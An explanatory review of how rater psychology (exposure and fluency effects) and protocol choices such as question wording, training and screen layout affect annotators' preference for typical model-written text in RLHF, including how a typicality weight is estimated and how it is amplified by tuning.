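# How rater instructions, time limits and interface design affect annotators' preference for typical text

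## What raters are asked to do and why typical text appeals to them

In preference annotation, raters read texts written by a language model and choose the better one. Companies and research groups tune chatbots on these choices, so raters' tastes influence how the models write. Raters may prefer text that is familiar and easy to understand. The people who design the task choose the instructions, time limits and interface, and each choice could strengthen or weaken that preference.

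### From a choice to a tuned model

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers use human feedback to train it to do so. According to the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023), this feedback can be a score, a ranking of several responses, a written comment or a correction. Scores are easy to use, but reducing a response to one number can be a hard and ill-defined task for people, and scores may not separate two responses of similar quality. Rankings tend to be easier to collect, which may be why developers often prefer them for improving a model, since that requires a great many judgments.

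In the smallest ranking, a rater picks one of two responses that the model wrote to the same prompt. The two responses and the label recording the rater's choice form a preference pair. The elicitation question is the exact question the rater answers, such as "Which is more helpful?" The collection protocol is all the conditions under which raters judge: the question, instructions, time, pay, display and checks.

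In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read chatbot responses when choosing between them. They paid 300 participants $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of responses from a public set of conversations. Prompt and responses together averaged 356 words. The text was blurry until the participant moved the mouse over it, which let the software log what each person read and for how long. In 54% of trials, participants went back to a part they had already left. They re-read the response they ended up choosing in 38.4% of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4%. They also skipped the later parts of responses more than the earlier parts, possibly to save effort. The exact rates may not transfer to a normal interface, because reading through a moving window is more laborious, but raters who read only part of a response may rely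 on first impressions.

Nobody can ask raters about every response a model might write. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

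Suppose response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, that a rater picks A. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same result because only the gap matters, and equal rewards would give 50%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include raters' reasons, so a rater who picks A because it is correct and one who picks it because it reads smoothly contribute the same label.

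In the last step, the developers tune the language model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it started. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the base model. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and tunes directly on the pairs.

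Because of that multiplication, even a slight preference among raters matters. If the base model writes two responses equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher, raters would choose that one 52.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference too small to notice when looking through the data. With β at 0.1, the ideal tuned model writes it 73% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal and β varies from project to project, but in general tuning can turn a slight preference into a much stronger one.

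In one experiment, raters slightly favoured text containing words that a tuned language model overuses. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first compared the base and tuned versions of one of Meta's Llama models and listed the words that the tuned version uses far more often. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. They then imitated preference collection with 30 pairs of scientific abstracts, each about 100 words long, in which one abstract contained many of the listed words and the other contained few. Participants came from African and Southeast Asian countries where English is an official or widely used language, because companies often recruit raters in the Global South. They were given the loose instruction to say "which alternative you overall prefer". Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4%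 favoured the abstract with more of the listed words, which corresponds to a reward gap of just under 0.1.

The base model hardly ever uses the listed words, so Juzek and Ward's raters leaned very slightly towards vocabulary that is untypical by the base model's standard. Their experiment shows that raters can share a small preference of the kind that tuning enlarges, but it is not evidence that they prefer probable text.

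### Typical, familiar and easy to read

Typical text is text to which a base model assigns high probability. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the log-probability of a response given its prompt, reasoning that a model trained to predict a vast amount of ordinary writing has learned what it looks like. The definition doesn't depend on a reader's judgment.

Familiarity is a reader's sense of having met something before, so it depends on what that person has read. Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, divide it into perceptual fluency, which is how easily a reader can make out what is physically there, and conceptual fluency, which is how easily they can work out what it means. A clearer typeface, for example, raises perceptual fluency without changing the words.

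The three often go together, so people treat them as one, but a text can easily have one without another. "The stairs forgive nobody" is short and plain, but a base model would give it a rather low probability. A base model can predict long stretches of a software licence that most people find hard to read. The safety announcement on an aeroplane is familiar to anyone who flies, but dull.

Typicality bias is a preference for the more typical of two texts that do the task equally well. Zhang and colleagues, who named the bias, found signs of it in existing preference data. They attribute it to psychology, since people like what is familiar and fluent, and typical text tends to be both. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that human writing does not sit at the most probable end of a language model's range, so being hard to predict does not in itself make text worse. But the quality of generated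 text falls at both ends of that range, and text that a model produces by sampling improbable words is often incoherent. A rater who rejects the less probable of two responses may therefore be right, which is why the definition requires the texts to do the task equally well. A design that stopped raters from ever preferring the more probable text would discard good judgments along with biased ones.

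### Repetition and liking

The psychological half of the explanation goes back to *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968), which proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to make people like it more. In the first experiment, 72 people, tested one at a time, saw seven-letter nonsense words on cards for about two seconds each and pronounced them after the experimenter. Each person saw two words 25 times, two words 10 times, and others 5 times, twice, once or never. Zajonc rotated the words across these frequencies so that their sounds could not explain the results. He then told participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good), what each one meant. For all twelve words, people who had seen the word more often gave it better ratings.

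Pronouncing a word gets easier with practice, and that alone might have produced the result. A second experiment therefore used Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. In a third, participants saw yearbook photographs of men and said how much they might like each one.

| Material | Mean rating with no exposure | Mean rating after 25 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 |
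| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 |

A gain of about one point on a seven-point scale is large for such a small cause. But the ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised them as much as going from ten to twenty. Zajonc concluded that the effect should be tiny or absent for very familiar things. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found no effect for common English words.

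This makes it hard to explain raters' choices by mere exposure. Raters have already seen nearly every word in a chatbot's response thousands of times, so seeing it a few more times should make no difference. The evidence on ordinary words is correlational. Zajonc reports a study in which people chose the "most pleasantly toned" word from pairs that sound alike but differ in how common they are. They chose the more common word in 1,836 of 3,132 cases, or 59%. The task is similar in form to choosing between two responses in a preference pair. But more common words also tend to name more pleasant things. In 126 of the 154 pairs of opposites that Zajonc collected, most people judged the more frequent word to have the more favourable meaning. The correlation may therefore arise because seeing a word often makes people like it, or because people talk more about things they like.

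### Ease and liking

Raters have rarely seen the exact response they are judging, so familiarity can make typical text appealing only if liking extends from things people have seen to new things of the same kind. Reber and colleagues review some experiments on this. Gordon and Holyoak showed people strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules, then asked how much they liked new strings. People preferred the new strings that followed the rules. In another experiment, participants studied dot patterns that all varied around one central pattern, which they never saw. Later they liked the central pattern better than other new ones and wrongly remembered having seen it. These new items, which fit the regularities of what people had already seen, are probably the closest laboratory analogues of typical text, though a string of letters is very different from a 140-word answer about cooking.

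Reber and colleagues argue that these results have ease of processing in common, and that it raises liking even without repetition. To test this, they showed people slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects. Just before each picture, they flashed a faint outline of either the same object or a different one, too briefly for people to notice. A matching outline made people recognise the picture faster and like it more. People also liked a picture of a lock more after reading "key" than after reading an unrelated word, and a directly matching word increased liking further.

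In a further experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people circles with strong or weak contrast against their background for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. Contrast affected how attractive people found the circles at short exposures, but not at ten seconds. This suggests that people liked how easy the high-contrast circles were to see, rather than the contrast itself. A preference for contrast itself should have persisted at ten seconds, when anyone can make out even a pale circle.

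In the proposed mechanism, easy processing produces a small pleasant feeling, which people take for their response to the object. There is physiological evidence for the feeling, since activity over the muscle used in smiling increased within three seconds of an easy stimulus, before participants had given any judgment. However, people discount the feeling when they have another explanation for it.

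### What has held up

The exposure effect appears in many experiments but not in others. Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, pooled two decades of studies after Zajonc and found that the size of the effect depends on many conditions, including the type and complexity of the material, the length and number of exposures, and whether people recognise what they saw. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four similar experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults, which found substantial evidence against any effect of repetition on liking for faces. The same participants did prefer younger faces to older ones, so the procedure could detect a preference. People may be reluctant to say they dislike someone based only on a photograph, which would make faces a special case.

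Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, lists other failures and suspects that more have gone unpublished. In her own six experiments, people liked letters, non-words and abstract images more when they had to keep them in mind than when they merely attended to them. This complicates the usual fluency account, which predicts roughly the opposite, because someone who clearly remembers an item should be less likely to mistake the ease of processing it for merit. Several of the central fluency experiments come from Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman's own groups, and their review gives the direction of the effects far more often than the size. The experiments make the mechanism plausible but do not show in how many preference pairs it would change the rater's choice.

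Across studies of repeated exposure, liking tends to rise, level off and then fall. In an experiment by Van den Bergh and Vrana, summarised by Reber and colleagues, liking grew up to nine exposures. After 27, it had grown further among people for whom the repetition was inconspicuous, but had dropped where the repetition was obvious. Training also affects preference, as musical novices prefer the most standard chord progressions while experts show no such preference. Graf and Landwehr (2017) point out in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* that a separate body of research links aesthetic preference to material that is difficult to process.

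Something like over-exposure has probably happened with chatbot prose. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing any of the 21 most notorious "AI words", such as "delve", partly because readers had begun to turn against them. A rater in the third month of the job, who has read thousands of responses with the same cheerful opening, may like the style less with each exposure, while a newcomer may still be growing to like it. If so, the same protocol could yield a preference for typical text from newcomers and irritation with it from experienced raters.

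Designers of annotation tasks can't change what raters have already read, but they can change the instructions, the time allowed for each judgment and the display. Each of these may affect how much raters rely on fluency and familiarity when they choose. No known experiment has varied any of the three and directly measured the preference for typical model-written text. The available evidence comes from related research on how people choose among ideas, on fluency and on other kinds of annotation. It applies imperfectly to preference pairs, and some of it fits better than the rest.

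## Measuring how strongly a protocol favours typical text

A designer needs a measure of typicality bias to tell whether new instructions or a longer time limit reduce it. Zhang and colleagues (October 2025, later at ICML 2026) use two. The typicality weight estimates how much typicality adds to a rating when quality is equal. The typicality rate is easier to calculate but does not control for quality.

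### The typicality weight

Zhang and colleagues split the reward for a response into three parts:

r = q + α log p + e

Here q is how well the response does the task, p is the probability that the base model assigns to the response given the prompt, e is an error term that depends only on the prompt, and α is the typicality weight. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward, while an α of zero means typicality doesn't affect the reward.

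When two responses to the same prompt are equally good, q and e are the same for both and drop out of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α (log pA − log pB)))

An analyst who has many such pairs can therefore estimate α by finding the value that makes the raters' actual choices most probable.

The model assumes that the reward keeps rising with log-probability, which is not quite true. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 short machine-written passages from across the range of probability. Ratings rose with log-probability up to a point and then fell, because the most probable passages tended to repeat themselves or the prompt. But fewer than 0.5% of the language model's ordinary samples lay beyond that point, so a straight line is a tolerable approximation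 for the responses that raters normally see.

### Scoring how typical a response is

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested language models as judges of short stories, but its scoring method works equally well for human raters' choices. The analyst feeds the text to a base model one token at a time and takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually comes next. The average over all tokens is the surprise score, measured in nats, and it is low for typical text. A score of 2 nats corresponds to an average probability of about 14% per token.

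Log-probability needs to be averaged over tokens because each extra token lowers the total, so almost any short response would otherwise count as more typical than a long one. But averaging can make short texts look less typical than they are, because the first few tokens are hard to predict without context and make up much of a short text's average. When *Is the Judge Its Twin?* scored stories on their own, the one-word story "Silence" came out at 6.2 nats per token, while base-model stories average about 2. To correct for this, the paper put the writing prompt before each story and averaged over the story's tokens only.

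The choice of base model can also bias the measurement, because a model assigns high probability to its own output. If it scores a pair that includes one of its own responses, that response will look more typical than it is. Using a base model from a different family than the models that wrote the responses avoids the problem.

### What the HelpSteer ratings show

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed quality ratings separate from raters' overall preference. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had published 37,120 responses with such ratings in *HelpSteer*. An NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each prompt, and about 200 trained raters in the United States scored them from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters scored each response independently, so the data contain no side-by-side choices.

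Zhang and colleagues built 6,874 pairs after the responses had been rated. Each pair contained two responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and the one with the higher helpfulness score counted as the winner. They then calculated each response's average log-probability per token and fitted α to the differences within pairs. α was 0.57 when the base version of Llama 3.1 405B measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM 4.5, an unrelated base model, did. The standard error was 0.07 in both cases, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

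In these pairs, each standard deviation of difference in typicality multiplies the odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47, which implies that a standard deviation is about 0.6 nats per token. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time, about nine percentage points above an even chance. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the difference in win rate between a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival and a response one standard deviation more typical.

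A strength of the test is that one model wrote all the HelpSteer responses with the same settings, so differences in training can't explain the raters' preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* paired stories from different stages of a model's training, and could not separate a preference for less predictable stories from a preference for stories by the more fully trained model. Some of its estimates changed sign when the analysis included the difference in training stage.

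However, the fit requires one response in each pair to be the winner, so it presumably leaves out pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.85 in HelpSteer, and two equally correct responses will often be equally helpful. The estimate therefore describes pairs in which something other than correctness led raters to score one response as more helpful, and typicality probably matters in a smaller share of all pairs than the 59% suggests.

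Zhang and colleagues also fitted α to all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness, and got 0.46 and 0.49. Judging by the odds ratios, pairs in this larger set differ about twice as much in typicality as the matched ones. Responses that differ in correctness evidently tend to differ in typicality too, so an estimate that ignored correctness would be hard to interpret.

### The typicality rate

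Most preference datasets have no separate score for correctness. For these, Zhang and colleagues calculated the typicality rate, the share of pairs in which the preferred response is also the more probable one. They drew 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets, including the successor to HelpSteer introduced in *HelpSteer2* (2024), and scored them with five base models.

| Dataset | Who judged the responses | Typicality rate, lowest to highest of five base models |
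|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | Human raters | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human raters | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture of sources | 58.8% to 61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues put the rates of preference for typical text at 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, and most are in that range. But only two of the datasets used human judgments alone, and for TL;DR the excess is as small as 1.6 points. A sample of 2,500 pairs has a margin of error of about two points, so an excess of 1.6 points is compatible with no preference.

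If differences in typicality are roughly normally distributed, the weight of 0.57 from the matched HelpSteer pairs converts to a typicality rate of about 57%. This is close to the rates in the table, but those include the effect of quality. In HelpSteer2, correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, so raters had little other reason to prefer a response. The more correct response was probably also the more typical one, which could account for much of the rate.

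A protocol with no typicality bias could therefore have a rate above 50%. The rate is more useful for comparing two protocols on the same pairs, because response quality is then the same for both.

### From raters' choices to the tuned model

Ideal tuning, as explained earlier, multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(r/β). Substituting the reward with a typicality term gives

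p × exp((q + α log p + e) / β)

The error e is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when the results are rescaled to sum to one. The exponential of (α/β) log p is p raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the original p gives

tuned probability ∝ p^γ × exp(q/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

With no typicality bias, γ is 1 and only quality changes the base model's probabilities. When α is positive, γ is above 1, and probable responses gain probability at the expense of improbable ones, even if all are equally good.

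Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, γ is 2, so the tuned model's probabilities are the squares of these, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, each divided by their sum, 0.38. A protocol that halved α would lower γ to 1.5.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Chance that two requests get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
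| Tuned, γ = 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Tuned, γ = 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The last column is the collision probability, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses to measure how varied a model's responses are. In this example, halving α removes slightly more than half of the extra repetition. A developer could get the same γ by doubling β, but β also divides q, so the tuned model would learn less from raters about quality than if α were halved.

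The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of n tokens, the total is n times the average, so the matching weight is 0.57/n. HelpSteer responses average 497 characters, or perhaps 120 tokens, which makes the weight about 0.005 and, with β at 0.1, γ about 1.05. For a joke of 15 tokens, γ would be about 1.4. Putting 0.57 into the formula without dividing by n would wrongly give 6.7. A weight fitted per token therefore gives a different γ for each response length.

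Even an exponent of 1.05 has a large effect, because per-token differences add up over a whole response. Two 120-token responses that differ by 0.6 nats per token differ by 72 nats in total. The reward gap between them is 0.57 × 0.6, or 0.34. With β at 0.1, ideal tuning multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical response by exp(3.4), which is about 30.

Other training stages can also make models more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed two families of small open models through training and scored their stories with an unrelated base model. In the Zephyr family, stories were 24.9% less surprising than those from the family's own base model after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and 24.0% less surprising after the preference tuning that followed. In the OLMo-2 family, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. So in both families the whole increase in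 predictability came before preference tuning began. Skobelev and colleagues cite other work in which the stage with the largest loss of diversity differs from model to model. A designer therefore can't work out α from how repetitive a finished chatbot is, and a less biased protocol may leave much of the repetition in place.

### Quality, taste or bias

Among equally correct responses in HelpSteer, raters scored the more typical ones as more helpful. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as bias, but it could partly reflect differences in coherence. Raters were instructed to judge correctness by whether a response had its facts right and covered everything the prompt required. Coherence covered whether a reader could follow the response and whether it contradicted or repeated itself. Zhang and colleagues did not match the pairs on coherence, which correlates with helpfulness at 0.63.

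Wang and colleagues used a base model's perplexity as an automatic measure of coherence when they tested models trained on their data. Perplexity is the exponential of the surprise score, and they first checked that it could tell texts from shuffled copies at least 98.5% of the time. The same quantity is therefore used to measure quality in one paper and typicality in the other. If the less typical response in a pair was also harder to follow, raters were right to give it a lower score.

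Outright incoherence probably explains little of the result. The average coherence score was 3.3 out of 4, and the model that wrote the responses chose each word from only the most probable options, which excludes most of the odd word choices that make a text incoherent. But slightly clumsier sentences in some of the pairs might be enough to produce the nine-point advantage.

Some of α could also be a preference for length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed people's ratings of chatbot responses and found that length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.58 for coherence. Later tokens in a text have more context before them and tend to be easier to predict, so long responses may also have higher average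 log-probabilities.

Such preferences vary in strength between collections. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer but only 0.06 in HelpSteer2. If α includes a preference for length, it could fall from one collection to the next even if raters respond to typical text in the same way.

An analyst could test these explanations with the existing data by adding HelpSteer's scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity to the fit, along with length, and seeing how much of α remains. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* already includes the difference in length in its analysis for this reason. If α fell close to zero, clarity and length would be the better explanation. But the coherence scores come from the same raters, who may call a text coherent because they find it easy to read. Adjusting for the scores would then remove some of the bias along with the quality. Independent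 readers who look for specific faults, such as contradictions and missing steps, would provide a cleaner control.

If some of α remained after all this, it might still reflect genuine preference. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots' answers, notes that the effect of style is hard to separate from such preference. It attributes many style effects to ordinary tendencies in human judgment rather than to rater error. That seems reasonable for many everyday requests. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle gains nothing from unusual phrasing, and ease of reading is itself a benefit.

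Raters may prefer typical text because they like it, or because they mistake ease of reading for merit, as the fluency research suggests people sometimes do. A mistaken preference should weaken when raters look again or learn more about the response, while a real liking should persist. Another test is whether other people share the preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines bias in a model judge as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. On 30 pairs, two people chose the version with headings and lists in 57% of their verdicts, and four of five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With only two people, the margin of error is 13 points. Paid raters could be compared in the same way with the people for whom the model is meant. If those people had a similar α when choosing between answers to their own questions, it would be hard to call the raters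 biased.

Raters' sincere preferences can lead to a result that nobody wanted. A rater who prefers the most typical joke chooses it once, but the tuned model may then tell it to everyone who asks for a joke. The rater's choice records which joke they preferred, but not how often people want to hear it.

### Changing the text instead of matching it

An experiment could settle more than a reanalysis because the experimenter decides how the two texts differ. Juzek and Ward's test comes closest. It compared abstracts containing many or few of the words that tuned models overuse. A model wrote both abstracts in each pair from the same keywords and at nearly the same length, which removes two of the explanations that HelpSteer leaves open. Raters chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time overall, but only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the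 time when it didn't. These percentages imply that "nuanced" appeared in about eight of the 30 pairs.

Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison. They suggest that raters noticed the word and disliked it, as with "delve". If so, raters can mark a text down for a word they recognise as typical of chatbots, while other words on the same list count in its favour. A single weight for the whole list would average these opposing effects and might come out near zero.

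The significance test also overstates the certainty of the overall result, because it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them and each pair of abstracts received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and it gives the same estimate of 52.4%. However, the test they report for this model compares the estimate with zero instead of 50%, the value that would indicate no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%.

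Their possible explanations also divide into taste and bias. Raters may come from places or generations where these words are more common, in which case their choice reflects how they like English to sound. Or they may skim unfamiliar abstracts and take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. A different protocol could reduce skimming, but changing the taste would require different raters.

The experiment varied particular words rather than probability itself. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tried to build pairs of stories that differed in probability but not in quality, using Zephyr as the writer. Asking Zephyr for improbable stories did not make them less predictable. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often, increased surprise by 0.77 nats per token but lowered quality. In the four pairs that two readers checked, the higher-temperature stories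 scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while their partners all scored 5. The story that scored 2 contradicts itself, with a map showing a river that the next line says has not existed for centuries. Choosing the most and least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories gave a gap of only 0.18 nats, and two of the four less predictable stories selected for checking were still badly broken.

The two readers, who did not know which story was which, preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, so the readers often had good reason for a preference that a naive analysis would count as typicality bias. One of the less predictable stories scored 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, and both readers judged it better and more creative than its partner, but the model did not write such stories reliably. A stronger model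 or human authors might supply enough of them, provided that independent readers check each story's quality before raters compare them.

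## Wording the question and stating its purpose

The elicitation question and the instructions around it are the easiest parts of a protocol to change. A designer can reword the question, pick different examples or alter the task framing, meaning what raters are told about the purpose of their work and the use of their labels. Any of these changes might make raters more or less inclined to choose typical text. How far they could shift raters' choices depends on what raters are currently supposed to reward.

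### What "helpful" and "better" leave open

OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The requests varied widely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the project, sorts about 48,000 prompts by use; 45% were requests for a piece of writing and another 11% were requests for ideas. Its sample prompts include a request for a reply to an email, for which a typical text would do well, but also requests for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal and an advertisement that should be "creative". The three criteria don't specify whether an unusual story is better than a conventional one.

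None of the five HelpSteer scales covers originality. Repetition counts against coherence only within a single response, so a rater who has seen the same joke in fifty other responses has no scale on which to mark it down.

OpenAI also used agreement with its own researchers to select raters. Candidates ranked several responses to a prompt by overall quality, and the company compared their rankings with the researchers'. This helps screen out careless raters. But if the researchers leaned towards conventional text, candidates who shared that taste were more likely to be hired, and rewording the question later would not change who had been selected to answer it.

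Even detailed principles leave raters a lot of freedom. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Buyl and colleagues in which raters had substantial discretion to interpret principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often reached different judgments.

Researchers who evaluate generated text have not agreed on their terms. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* reviewed 165 papers and found more than 200 terms for the aspects of quality that people judged. In *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human judges, only eight reported the wording and set-up of the questions. If two studies that omit these details reach different conclusions about how much people like fluent text, a reader usually can't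 check whether the questions differed. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) adds that abstract questions make it harder to tell why raters answered as they did.

Asking raters to judge helpfulness instead of overall preference may not remove the influence of fluency. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites psychological research in which how easily people could process a statement affected how true and how useful they thought it was. It recommends that evaluations separate ease of reading from qualities such as factual correctness. Because "helpful" is close in meaning to "useful", raters judging helpfulness may still reward smooth prose.

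Some questions practically require raters to prefer typical text. If the question is which response sounds more natural, raters who pick the more probable one have answered it properly, and a high typicality weight α means that they understood it. The same weight would be more worrying if the question was which response gives a better plot for a novel. An analyst therefore needs the exact wording to decide whether α measures a bias or only that raters did what the question asked.

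### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran an experiment in which groups of raters differed only in the question they answered. The participants judged paths through a simple computer game, not texts. In the game, a delivery vehicle moves around a grid, losing one point for each move and gaining one for each coin it collects and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these scores by playing, then chose one path from each pair of short paths they were shown.

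The researchers wanted to know whether people chose by the points a path earned or by the quality of the decisions behind it. Suppose a vehicle makes three moves away from its destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. Another makes three moves straight towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The path with the coins has the better immediate result, but it leaves the vehicle six squares further from its destination than the direct path does. The vehicle will lose six more points covering that distance, so the direct path is the better decision.

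Three groups of nine people answered different questions: the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had set the scores themselves, so they could calculate how well each standard predicted the choices.

People who answered the question about immediate outcomes paid slightly more attention to points than the neutral group did, and the difference was statistically significant. The question about decision-making also moved choices in the intended direction, but the shift could easily be chance. This may be because people already tend to judge the decisions without being told to, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noticed in their control groups, which left the question little to change. If text works the same way, asking for clear writing would have little effect on raters who already prefer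 it, but asking for a quality they normally overlook could have more.

A follow-up experiment, with ten people in each group, added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. The researchers wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, even when that depended on luck. Choices moved in that direction, but not significantly. They moved significantly towards the quality of the decisions, which was not the aim. The question that mentioned decision-making had no significant effect, and on one of the two measures choices moved slightly in the direction opposite to the one intended.

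The significance tests compare individual choices, although each person made many. With nine or ten people in a group, one or two with unusual habits could produce a difference of this size. So the evidence that wording matters in this game is weaker than the p-values suggest, and the evidence about what each wording does is even weaker.

Teaching people a standard had a larger effect. In a separate experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to calculate either the points or the quality of the decisions, using a worked example and practice with feedback. Participants then answered a question that matched their training, and both groups moved clearly towards the standard they had learned. In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, the researchers displayed the relevant figure beside each path without telling anyone to use it, and choices still shifted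 towards it.

The training did not always transfer to a new task. Participants learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged paths in a new game about a spaceship. Those who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned to judge decisions chose much like the control group and reported more trouble concentrating and following the standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired these participants. Closer agreement with the standard also did not always give a better reward model. After training on points in the original game, participants followed the standard well, but the reward functions fitted to their choices performed comparatively poorly.

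These results carry over to text only in part. The game has a score sheet, so the researchers could teach an exact rule and check whether people followed it, but no such rule exists for a recipe or a short story. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also expect their methods to matter mainly for long sequences of decisions. Most tuning of language models treats a whole response as one step, and in that case the standards the researchers compared make the same predictions. Their experiments still suggest that people with the same information about the same items can choose differently when the question changes, and that a designer can't safely predict the direction of the change from the wording. A designer who rewords a question has to test it, for instance by checking whether raters contradict themselves when asked about the same item again in different words.

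Training raters might be the better way to reduce typicality bias. They could practise on pairs of equally good responses that differ in probability, and get feedback whenever they reject a response just because its phrasing is unfamiliar. The interface could also display a surprise score beside each response. But the game suggests that people use a number when they see one, and raters who simply picked the higher score would reward incoherent text along with original text.

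### Screens, order and examples

Survey researchers have studied question wording for decades. In one well-known case, people's answers depend on whether they are asked about forbidding or allowing cigarette advertisements on television. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) note in *Annotation Sensitivity* that such effects are stronger for questions of opinion than of fact. A rater's overall preference between two chatbot responses is mostly an opinion, whereas a correctness score is closer to a judgment of fact. Rewording should therefore affect preferences more than correctness scores.

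Kern and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of questions matters when the definitions stay the same. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same tutorial and was randomly assigned to one of five arrangements. Each arrangement produced about 9,000 annotations, three per tweet.

| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
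|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of tweets that people called offensive varied by more than seven percentage points, and the share they called hate speech varied by almost as much. These differences are about as large as most of the preferences for typical text in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. However, people who see both labels on one screen may tick fewer boxes overall. In a side-by-side choice, a general reluctance to tick boxes would affect both responses and largely cancel out, so the figures apply better to yes-or-no labels than to preference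 pairs.

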